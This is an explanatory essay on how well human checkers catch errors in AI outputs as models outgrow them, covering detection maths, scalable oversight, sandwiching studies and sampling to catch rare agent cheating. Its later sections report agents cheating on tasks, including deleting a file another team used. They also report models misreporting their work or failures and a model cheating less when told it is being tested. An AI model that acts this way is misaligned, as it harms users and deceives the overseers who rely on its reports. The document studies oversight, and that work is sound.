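# Which human skills for checking AI outputs survive as models surpass their checkers

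## What checking means when the model knows more than the checker

A checker is a person who decides whether to accept or reject an AI model's output, such as a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis or a programmer reading a proposed code change. For most of the short history of language models, the checker knew more about the task than the model did, and checking largely meant comparing the output with what a competent person would have written. On a growing number of tasks, the model now knows more than the checker, and it is less obvious what the checker's effort adds.

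The alternative to checking is deference, which means accepting the model's answer without examining it. Deference takes no time and is as accurate as the model, so it improves as models do. Two rates describe how checking differs from deference. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the checker rejects. Someone who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but a false alarm rate of 100%, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

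### Why checking can be easier than producing

Finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes much more work than checking the answer. Someone with pencil and paper has to try the primes in turn, and twenty-two of them fail before the twenty-third, 83, divides evenly. Checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes, where confirming the factors takes a split second but finding them is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that difference.

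*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual explanation of why checking an answer is easier than producing one. Producing an answer means searching a vast space of candidates, while checking means looking at only one. But this advantage doesn't help a checker who lacks the knowledge the check requires. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models as checkers of solutions, found that some tasks, such as sudoku, are inherently easier to check than others, while for tasks such as factual recall, checking takes essentially the same knowledge as answering. For example, a person who doesn't know the year of a treaty can't tell that the model's year is wrong just by looking at it.

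Checking an answer can take as much work as producing it, or more. The AI researcher Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli benefits the general population would take years, though anyone can propose it in one sentence. In an extreme case from mathematics, writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops. The familiar examples of easy checking are partly a result of selection, since people tend to choose puzzles whose answers are easy to confirm.

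How hard an output is to check also depends on what the checker is asking. Wei's example of easy checking is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but which any layperson can quickly try out. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives the opposite example of code that may be straightforward to write, though showing that it has no security flaws can require a full audit or a formal proof. The examples differ because a user who clicks through the site tests only a handful of cases, while a security claim covers every input an attacker might try.

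A long synthesis is hard to check because it contains so many claims and because its worst fault may be an omission. If a model reads several hundred papers on flood defenses and writes a forty-page review, the checker may be able to compare each sentence with its source quickly, but has to repeat the search to find an important paper that was left out. The review will also contain judgments about how much a piece of evidence counts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that human experts disagree on such judgments, and that splitting a large question into smaller ones helps only if each piece is easier to judge than the whole. A forecast is even harder to check, because the fact that would settle it does not exist yet. The checker has to decide before then, using the reasoning and the past record of similar forecasts.

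Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, says in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) that people who create something generally know when it is finished, but people who check it have no clear point at which to stop, because they cannot tell in advance whether there is anything to find, where it is or what it looks like. For this sort of work, the check is an approximate judgment of quality. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that selecting outputs by such a judgment raises their expected quality but does not guarantee the quality of any one of them.

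### The test of survival

A checking skill survives, in the sense that matters here, if using it still improves on deference as the model's accuracy rises. For a question with two possible answers the condition is easy to write down, because rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one. Let *p* be the model's accuracy, *d* the checker's detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Deference is right with probability *p*. The checked answer is right with probability *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*d*, which is higher than *p* only when

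(1 − *p*)*d* > *pf*, or equivalently *d*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

The left side of the first inequality counts the errors that the checker catches, and the right side counts the good answers that the checker throws away. Consider a checker who catches 60% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones, working through 10,000 answers from successively better models:

| Model's accuracy | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Net change against deference |
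|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,200 | 400 | +800 |
| 90% | 600 | 450 | +150 |
| 95% | 300 | 475 | −175 |
| 99% | 60 | 495 | −435 |

The checker is as skilled in the last row as in the first, but there are fewer errors to catch, and the same false-alarm rate applies to more correct answers. The checker breaks even when the model's accuracy is about 92%. To be useful at 99%, a checker with the same detection rate would have to keep its false-alarm rate to roughly 0.6%.

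The calculation treats both mistakes as equally harmful, but they rarely are. A missed tumor is much worse than an unnecessary second scan. If catching an error has benefit *B* and a false alarm does harm *C*, the condition becomes (1 − *p*)*dB* > *pfC*, and a check that lowers raw accuracy may still be worth having. The checker's time also counts against the check. On open-ended tasks, rejecting an output doesn't supply a correct one.

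A checker who works out the answer alone and overrules the model whenever they disagree is only as accurate as they would be without it, so this kind of checking makes results worse when the model is more accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI system judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The system was right 87.7% of the time and the people, on average, 75.1%. Had those people overruled the system at every disagreement, accuracy would have dropped to 75.1%. To improve on the system's accuracy, a reviewer would have to overrule its wrong verdicts at more than seven times the rate at which they overruled its correct ones. A useful check on a more accurate model therefore has to rely on something other than the checker's own answer, or identify the cases where the checker is still more accurate.

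Some evidence suggests that such routes exist even on very hard problems. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three language models checked their own solutions to frontier mathematics problems step by step, and human annotators supplied the correct verdicts. Each model consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so checking was more accurate than deferring to the solutions. But these models were checking their own work, and a person who knows less than the model is in a weaker position.

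The checker can start by comparing the forty-page review of flood defenses with what they already know. They can spot-check it, which means inspecting a chosen part closely, or rely on routing, which sends a person only some outputs, usually those on which the model is least certain. Source tracing means finding the document a claim rests on and confirming that it supports the claim. A consistency probe is a set of related questions whose answers must fit together if all of them are right. A hydrologist can also use domain judgment to notice things in the text that a capable outsider cannot. The checker can weigh arguments, for instance by having two models defend opposite conclusions. They can also examine the specification, the exact statement of what the review was supposed to do, and ask whether it describes what anyone needed. All of these methods require the checker to stay attentive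 when errors are rare.

### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people supervise models on tasks they cannot judge reliably unaided. The meaning has shifted somewhat. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a 2016 definition, about making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and a 2022 definition, about supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight" for the second problem, because "scalable" can also suggest spreading oversight across many inputs. *Comprehension Audits* reports progress on these methods in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

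If nobody can judge a model's answers, nobody can tell whether the supervision worked. The standard way around this comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra's opening example was GPT-3, a language model trained on a great deal of writing about illness that still tended to imitate a random internet user when asked for health advice. Cotra asked how people who understood less about medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know they had it. Cotra argued that the interesting cases are "fuzzy" tasks, which have no adequate automatic score. Go is not one of them, because a program can learn from wins and losses no matter how little its human opponents understand its moves.

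Cotra proposed "sandwiching" a model between people who are less capable than it at some task and people who are more capable, then looking for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. For example, people who cannot program might supervise a coding model, aiming to match the standard of expert software engineers. People fluent in only one of two languages, with at most a dictionary for the other, might supervise a translation model.

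Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned this into an experimental design with three roles. The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort but lack some crucial knowledge or skill. They may question or retrain the model however they like, but may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have already written. The model has most of the knowledge the task needs but does not reliably apply it. The experts take part only at the end, when they score the result.

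The work has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep trying until they are convinced that the model performs well, and the experts then evaluate the result. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method of supervision and run the inner loop again. They aim for a method that works on the first attempt without the experts' evaluation, because no expert will be able to evaluate a model that outperforms them all.

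For their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design. Participants could only converse with the model, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task used specialized exam questions. The other used questions about stories of some 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes, which kept them as uninformed as the design requires. To keep participants' unaided ability below the model's, the researchers excluded one person from each group of five who had beaten the model without help, scoring 84% and 89%. Participants who consulted the model outperformed both the model alone and their own unaided efforts.

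A reader with only five minutes for a story still knows what a good answer would look like. A comment on Cotra's post described a harder case, in which a business owner knows what a contract should achieve but little about the law, while their lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. The commenter observed that people have faced this problem for centuries, and that an owner who is also a legal expert would still usually get a better contract. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) starts from a similar non-expert, who wants a piece of software but cannot fully state what it should do or verify the finished product. It moves the check to an earlier document, the list of requirements, which is much easier to assess than the software.

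### Where models stand in late 2026

Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, and for many tasks such experts are becoming scarce. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found that Anthropic's newest public model often works at the level of a human expert, and that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had the model rebuild a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Cross-checking, partly with other AI models, turned up no major errors. But the first version was joyless, and the model did not detect this or the other faults of taste that Mollick later pointed out.

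People are still clearly ahead of models on some work. The research organization Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best model met 65% of the standards set for employees. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that six models, including those two, still fell short of the employee standard. But Epoch had already removed one basic chart-making task from the test because a model could usually do it acceptably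 in one try. Within an ordinary job, then, a checker knows more than the model about some tasks and less about others, and the division changes as models improve.

### Knowing less, working slower, and facing a model that aims to please

A reviewer can be outmatched in different ways, which need different remedies. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an AI agent that operates outside the reviewer's expertise from one that acts faster than a person can review. Extra time does little for a reviewer who lacks expertise, unless they spend it acquiring that expertise. They need either help or a check that requires less knowledge than producing the answer did, such as multiplying 83 by 97 to check a factorization of 8,051.

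A slow reviewer may be able to judge every item correctly but not have time to read most of them. Someone who catches 90% of the errors in what they read, but reads a random 5% of the output, has an overall detection rate of 4.5%. How many errors this person catches depends almost entirely on choosing what to read. *Comprehension Audits* found no literature on how people could keep up with large volumes of AI output, such as the code that automated AI research produces.

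The remaining difficulty comes from training. Developers commonly use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. Jain and colleagues warn that when raters cannot tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, this training risks rewarding the appearance. The model's errors are then no longer random from the checker's point of view, because training tends to remove the mistakes that judges recognize and leave the ones they miss. The detection rate can therefore fall while the model's accuracy rises. The table above held the detection rate fixed at 60%, which may be too high for someone checking such a model.

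## Does a human check improve on accepting the answer?

On a two-option question, checking the model's answer improves on accepting it only when the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, *d*/*f*, is larger than the number of correct answers the model gives for every wrong one, *p*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose a checker rejects half of all wrong answers and a tenth of correct ones, so that *d*/*f* is 5. A model with 75% accuracy gives three correct answers for every wrong one. Out of 100 answers, the checker corrects 12.5 errors and spoils 7.5 correct answers, a gain of 5 points. A model with 95% accuracy gives nineteen correct answers for every wrong one, and the same checker corrects 2.5 errors and spoils 9.5 correct answers, a loss of 7 points. The checker breaks even when the model gives five correct answers for every wrong one, an accuracy of about 83%.

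The required ratio rises steeply as the model's accuracy approaches 100%. It is 3 at 75% accuracy, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Each time the model halves its error rate, the required ratio roughly doubles.

### Rejecting less often

A checker facing a better model can change how often they reject answers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, a term from the psychology of perception, in which the checker looks for cues that something is wrong. Wrong answers tend to look more suspicious than correct ones, but the two overlap, so the checker has to choose how suspicious an answer must look before they reject it. Raising this threshold lowers both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, but usually lowers the false alarm rate by a larger proportion, which raises *d*/*f*.

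The standard version of the theory assumes that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. The best threshold is then the level of suspicion that is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a correct one. For the checker above, the calculation gives these results:

| Model's accuracy | Gain with the old threshold | Best detection rate | Best false alarm rate | Gain with the best threshold |
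|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | +5.0 points | 41% | 6.7% | +5.3 points |
| 90% | −4.0 points | 14% | 0.9% | +0.6 points |
| 95% | −7.0 points | 5% | 0.2% | +0.1 points |

Adjusting the threshold lets the checker avoid the loss at 95%, but about nineteen in twenty errors then get through. On these assumptions, any real ability to tell wrong answers from right ones always keeps some value, though that value soon becomes tiny. Real checkers may do better or worse than the bell curves predict when they reject only the answers that seem most clearly wrong. Some errors are unmistakable, and a checker who rejects only those will reject almost no right answers. But a checker who is sometimes certain that a right answer is wrong will have false alarms at any threshold.

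People do not seem to adjust this way without help. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection theory to ten datasets containing over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. People were poor at telling correct advice from incorrect, and they followed too little of the advice overall. When their own first answer was wrong and the AI system's was right, they switched only 34% of the time. The clearest case was spotting fake hotel reviews, where the system was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, close to chance. These people would have done better by following more of the advice, even if they had become no better at judging it.

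### When a rejection leads to a second look

A rejection often doesn't settle the answer. A radiologist who doubts a model's reading can ask a colleague, and a programmer who distrusts a code change can run more tests. Let *s* be the chance that this second look restores a correct answer that the checker flagged by mistake, and let *t* be the chance that it replaces a flagged wrong answer with the right one. The check now improves on deference when

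(1 − *p*)*dt* > *pf*(1 − *s*), or equivalently *d*/*f* > [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *s*)/*t*].

An outright override on a two-option question has *s* = 0 and *t* = 1, so the original rule applies. On a four-option question, a checker who rightly rejects the model's answer still has to choose among the other three, so *t* is less than 1 and an override needs a higher *d*/*f* than on a two-option question.

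Suppose the second look reaches the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the model was right. The last factor is then 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, so the checker needs only a quarter of the original ratio. The checker who catches half of the errors and rejects a tenth of the good answers now breaks even when the model is about 95% accurate, instead of 83%. When the model is 75% accurate, the gain rises from 5 percentage points to 8.5. Near the new break-even point, however, checking takes a lot of work for little gain. With 10,000 answers from a model that is 95% accurate, the checker flags 1,200, of which 950 were already right, and the second looks produce a net gain of ten correct answers.

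The 80% has to hold for the flagged cases, which are likely to be harder than average. We can estimate what happens in practice from a study by Berger and colleagues, which compared ordinary advice with a procedure they call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system answer independently. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the advice breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by pairing people who had already judged the same cases unaided.

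The AI systems were right 77% of the time across the ten datasets. In about 21% of all cases the person initially disagreed with a correct system, and in about 13% with a wrong one. Multiplying these shares by the rates at which people changed their minds, or at which tiebreakers sided with the system, gives a rough comparison with deference for every 100 cases:

| Who settles a disagreement | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost | Net change against deference |
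|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, who never changes their mind | 13 | 21 | −8 |
| The first person, after seeing the advice | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| A second person, who hasn't seen the advice | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The advised people in the middle row had a detection rate of about 45% and a false alarm rate of about 18%, so their *d*/*f* was about 2.5. To improve on accepting the answers of a model that is right 77% of the time, they would have needed a ratio above about 3.3. These figures are averages over different tasks, and on some tasks the people were more accurate than the system.

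The second person helped by restoring correct answers. In disagreements, they sided with the system 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. People and systems tended to err on the same cases, so an independent person often repeated the system's error. Berger and colleagues found that the tiebreaker procedure beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points when they pooled the data. By the rough calculation above, that gain was only enough to match always accepting the system's answer. The procedure also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

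### Comparing the output with one's own answer

The simplest way to decide whether an answer looks wrong is to answer the question oneself and compare. A checker who overrules the model at every disagreement will be only as accurate as they would be alone, but a more selective checker overrules it only when confident that they know better. The sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues shows how useful selective overruling can be and how hard it is to distinguish from a deeper kind of checking.

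The exam questions in that experiment came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions ranging from school subjects to professional qualifications. The questions about stories came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. Both offered four options. Four people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with a chat assistant and another 100 without it. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model, far weaker than today's. The researchers also tested the model by itself in two ways. They asked it directly, and they had it write out its reasoning 20 times and used the answer from the version that an automatic scorer rated highest.

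| Share of questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model beat its best result by about 10 points on each task, a large improvement on deference. But Bowman and colleagues warned against relying on such conversations to oversee more capable systems. The participants learned the correct answer after each question, which supervisors of a superhuman model could not do. This feedback seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first half of the questions and the second. Participants also sometimes accepted confident falsehoods.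 On 84 of the MMLU questions, the pooled vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct.

The participants credited their success partly to careful questioning. They asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, asked about each option separately, and restarted the conversation to see whether the model would repeat its answers. If these techniques produced the gain, they might continue to work on models that know more than the people questioning them.

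In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts and found that longer questioning was associated with worse answers on MMLU. Participants sent an average of 4.52 messages on questions they got right and 5.60 on questions they got wrong. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and accuracy was highest when participants did not consult the model. The same pattern appeared in a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model, where the averages were 3.61 and 5.80.

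Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain may have come from participants answering the question themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they did not. The high accuracy on questions where people never consulted the model fits this explanation well. The length of a conversation is only indirect evidence for it, because a short conversation could also mean that the model gave a clear and correct reply at once. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the figures do not show that questioning the model did harm.

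The scores are also consistent with this. People and the directly questioned model each got 57.2% of the MMLU questions right. If their mistakes had been unrelated, at least one of them would have answered correctly on about 82% of the questions. A person who usually recognized which questions they knew could therefore have reached 75% without finding a flaw in anything the model wrote.

### Why this advantage shrinks

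The value of answering what one knows and deferring on the rest is easy to calculate. Suppose that the checker feels sure of a share *k* of the questions and gets a proportion *c* of those right. Let *q* be the model's accuracy on the same questions. The gain over deference is then

*k*(*c* − *q*).

For example, a checker might feel sure of 40% of the questions and be right on 95% of those. If they trust their own answers on those questions, they gain 10 points over accepting every answer from a model that is right 70% of the time. The gain falls to 0.4 points with a later model that is right 94% of the time, and becomes a loss of 1.2 points with one that is right 98% of the time, even though the checker knows as much as before and has the same grounds for confidence.

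The formula does not include the model's overall accuracy. A model may learn nearly everything a well-read layperson knows while still failing on advanced surgery. The layperson's answers then add nothing, even though the model still makes many mistakes. Models probably usually learn in this order, since widely known facts tend to appear often in their training text. The remaining errors are increasingly on questions where the checker has no answer to compare with the model's.

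Comparing an output with one's own knowledge remains useful where the checker knows something the model could not have learned. An engineer reading the forty-page review of flood defenses may have inspected one of the levees last week and found a crack that no document mentions. The review will be wrong about that levee however capable the model is. But telling the model about the crack before it starts is usually more efficient than looking for its consequences in forty pages afterward. The comparison is therefore most useful for things the checker did not think to mention, or did not realize were relevant until they saw the output.

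On the QuALITY stories, Recchia and colleagues found no relation between conversation length and accuracy. Participants sent an average of 4.53 messages when they were eventually right and 4.54 when they were wrong. This is probably because hardly anyone knew the answers in advance. The questions were about details of fictional stories, and five minutes was too short to read one. People still improved on the model by about 10 points, so they must have had some other way of finding its mistakes.

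Participants' notes in Bowman's study suggest which skill helped them on the reading task. One wrote that the most reliable strategy was to ask the model for a quotation containing the answer, then look for it in the story. Even when the model paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive term that they could search for. This is a simple form of source tracing, and it requires having the text at hand but not knowing the answer. People outperformed the same model on both tasks, but probably through different skills, only one of which requires the checker to know something that the model doesn't.

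### An experiment in which people could not know the answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment that made it hard for people to answer from their own knowledge. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four difficult two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language with a grammar based on logic. Participants could question OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, with guidance based on the techniques from Bowman's study, but could not use the web. Half of them also saw a one-turn debate, in which the model wrote one argument for each option. The researchers had recorded the model's direct answers beforehand and chosen the questions so that these answers were right on exactly three of the four.

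The model alone scored 75%. People who only talked with it scored 69%, significantly worse than if they had accepted its answers. Those who also saw the two arguments scored 73%, a shortfall small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did much better than the 55% participants scored unaided, so a study that compared them only with unaided people would have reported a clear success.

A longer version of the paper, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), contains enough detail to estimate the two rates. The model's recorded answer was wrong once for each of the 192 participants. Participants finished with the right answer in 72 of those cases, a detection rate of 37.5%. Combined with their overall accuracy of 71%, this implies a false alarm rate of about 18%. The resulting *d*/*f* is about 2.1, below the 3 required for a model with 75% accuracy.

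Even the 37.5% overstates how often people found an error. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation, although its recorded answer had been wrong, so the participant only had to agree with it. In four others, the participants appear to have selected the opposite of what they meant. Only one person reported already knowing the answer. In 40 cases, participants drew out contradictions, combined information from several replies, or did both.

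Participants' confidence in their own answers was not much help either. On the questions where they said they were doing better than guessing, their unaided accuracy (*c* in the formula above) was 60%, while the model was right on 75% of all questions. Overruling the model whenever they felt this confident would probably have lowered their accuracy on those questions, although the paper does not report the model's score on that subset.

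Recchia and colleagues list several reasons not to generalize too far. People recruited online may vary in how seriously they take such a task. The participants spent a median of seven minutes on each question, which may not have been enough, and they had no outside source for checking what the model told them. (The main experiment, which followed, allowed web research.) The model's answers also changed during conversation, which makes it harder to tell when people had resisted a mistake. The result covers simple methods on two-option questions, and the researchers say it tells us little about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They recommend that tests of more elaborate methods check whether those methods outperform simple deference.

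### Who gains from working with AI

A single experiment can fail because of its participants or its questions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that measured people alone, the AI system alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

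People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The second figure combines two cases. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54), so human involvement made the results worse than simply accepting the AI's answers.

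Two of the tasks in one study show the difference especially clearly because participants came from the same pool and used the same interface, and the AI system was 73% accurate on both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The people looking at birds raised accuracy from 73% to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the system's 27 errors per 100 images. The people reading hotel reviews introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves and when to trust the system. If that is right, judging advice well depends largely on being able to do the task, and a person whom the model has overtaken loses much of both abilities at once.

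The kind of task also made a statistically significant difference. On decision tasks, where people chose from fixed options, the combination did worse than the better performer alone (*g* = −0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing or making images, it did slightly better (*g* = 0.19), although with only 34 results this could have been chance. Deciding whether to accept an output is a decision task. In creation tasks, a person can also contribute ideas that the model did not have, so gains in writing are weak evidence that people can catch a model's errors.

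Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative AI, the kind that includes language models. An automated update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative systems and shares almost no studies with the first analysis. Its AI agents search for new papers and extract the results on a regular schedule. By October 2026, it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. As in the first analysis, people and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Removing experiments with unusually extreme results reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

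Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, came with a measurement of the AI system working alone. The rest can show that people do better with AI, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone. The update also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of the models in it are probably well behind those available in late 2026. And the results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

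In the update, experiments that divided the work, so that people and AI handled different parts of a task, showed somewhat better combined results than those that did not. The earlier analysis had only three such experiments, too few to tell whether dividing the work helped. The researchers treat the new finding as a hypothesis, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. The finding fits the arithmetic of *k*(*c* − *q*), since a sensible division gives each side the parts on which it is more accurate.

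None of these comparisons changes the AI's accuracy while keeping the task and the check the same. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) does. Its 373 participants judged whether short personal stories, for instance about a car accident or an operation, were true. Each participant saw ratings that appeared to come from a lie detector and could then give their own. The researchers had constructed the detector's ratings from the known answers to make it 54% accurate for some participants and 89% accurate for others.

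The study measured performance by the area under the curve, here the chance that a randomly chosen true story is rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Participants raised the weak detector's score from 0.54 to 0.57, which was not a statistically significant improvement, and lowered the strong detector's from 0.90 to 0.76. They noticed the difference between the detectors and stayed closer to the strong one's judgment when it called a story a lie, but not nearly close enough.

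Earlier research had found that untrained people detect lies no better than chance, so these participants had little basis of their own for checking the detector's rating, though many believed they had more. The more highly participants rated their own performance relative to the detector's, the further their judgments tended to depart from its ratings.

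## Choosing what to check: random samples, hard spots and uncertain cases

A spot-check involves choosing which items to inspect and then judging them, and someone who knows nothing about the subject can do the choosing well. An editor with no training in hydrology can number the factual claims in the review of flood defenses, have a computer pick 30 at random, and send them to a hydrologist. This sample is as good as one the hydrologist would draw, and the method will work just as well when a better model writes the next review. Judging the claims, however, may take knowledge that few people have, or that the model has and the checker lacks.

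### How large a random sample has to be

Let *e* be the model's error rate, which is 1 − *p* in the earlier notation. The chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of including at least one error, the checker needs this to be no more than 5%, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *e*), rounded up.

To have at least a 95% chance of including an error, a random sample needs 29 items at an error rate of 10%, 299 at 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%. For small error rates, the required sample size is close to 3 divided by the error rate, so checking a model that makes a tenth as many errors takes a sample about ten times as large.

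Sampling an error only helps if the checker recognizes it. If they catch a share *d* of the errors they inspect, *e* in the formula becomes *ed*. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants who could not know the answers detected 37.5% of errors. At that detection rate, a checker would need 798 items instead of 299 to catch an error when the error rate is 1%. A better model can therefore increase the necessary sample in two ways, by making fewer errors and by making errors that are harder to see.

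False alarms do less damage here than when a checker overrules answers one by one. With a false alarm rate of 5%, a checker who inspects 299 items from a model with a 1% error rate will wrongly flag about 15 correct ones, several times the number of real errors. But no answer has to change just because it was flagged. An expert can recheck the flagged items, which is much less work than inspecting all 299.

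### Sampling agents that rarely cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files and deleted a large one that another team was still using. Faisal also gives the rates for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7. The formula turns each rate into a number of runs:

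| Model | Cheating rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a cheat | Runs needed if the checker recognizes 60% of cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 | 623 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 72 | 121 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 | 61 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 | 9 |

Anyone who watches Grok 4.7 for an afternoon will probably see it cheat, but someone could use GPT-6.2 Astra for months without seeing it cheat. These cheating rates are uncertain because Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of cheating, a checker would need to read 249 random runs at the low end of that interval and 37 at the high end.

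An average over scenarios can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a similar pattern on a different benchmark that is still unfinished. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments but cheated often in two of them, for an average of about 10%. Someone would see cheating quickly if their work resembled those two environments, but otherwise might never see it.

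The same post shows how a checker can look at an error and still miss it. An automated grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. peralice skimmed them and assumed the marks were bugs in the grader, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Automated monitors miss cases too. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), used a language model to look for cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. Rates measured this way are closer to *ed* than to *e*.

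### What a clean sample shows

If a checker who recognizes every error inspects 299 random outputs and finds none, the error rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% or more would produce a sample with no errors at most 5% of the time. The rate could still be 0.9%, in which case the next 10,000 outputs would contain about 90 errors that the sample does nothing to correct. Sampling is better than accepting the outputs unchecked only if the result can change what happens to the rest, for instance if one confirmed error holds back the whole batch.

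The sample also has to come from the work the checker cares about. In one environment, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line telling the model the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative. Still, it is a reason to sample from real use whenever possible, since good behavior in a recognizable test may not carry over.

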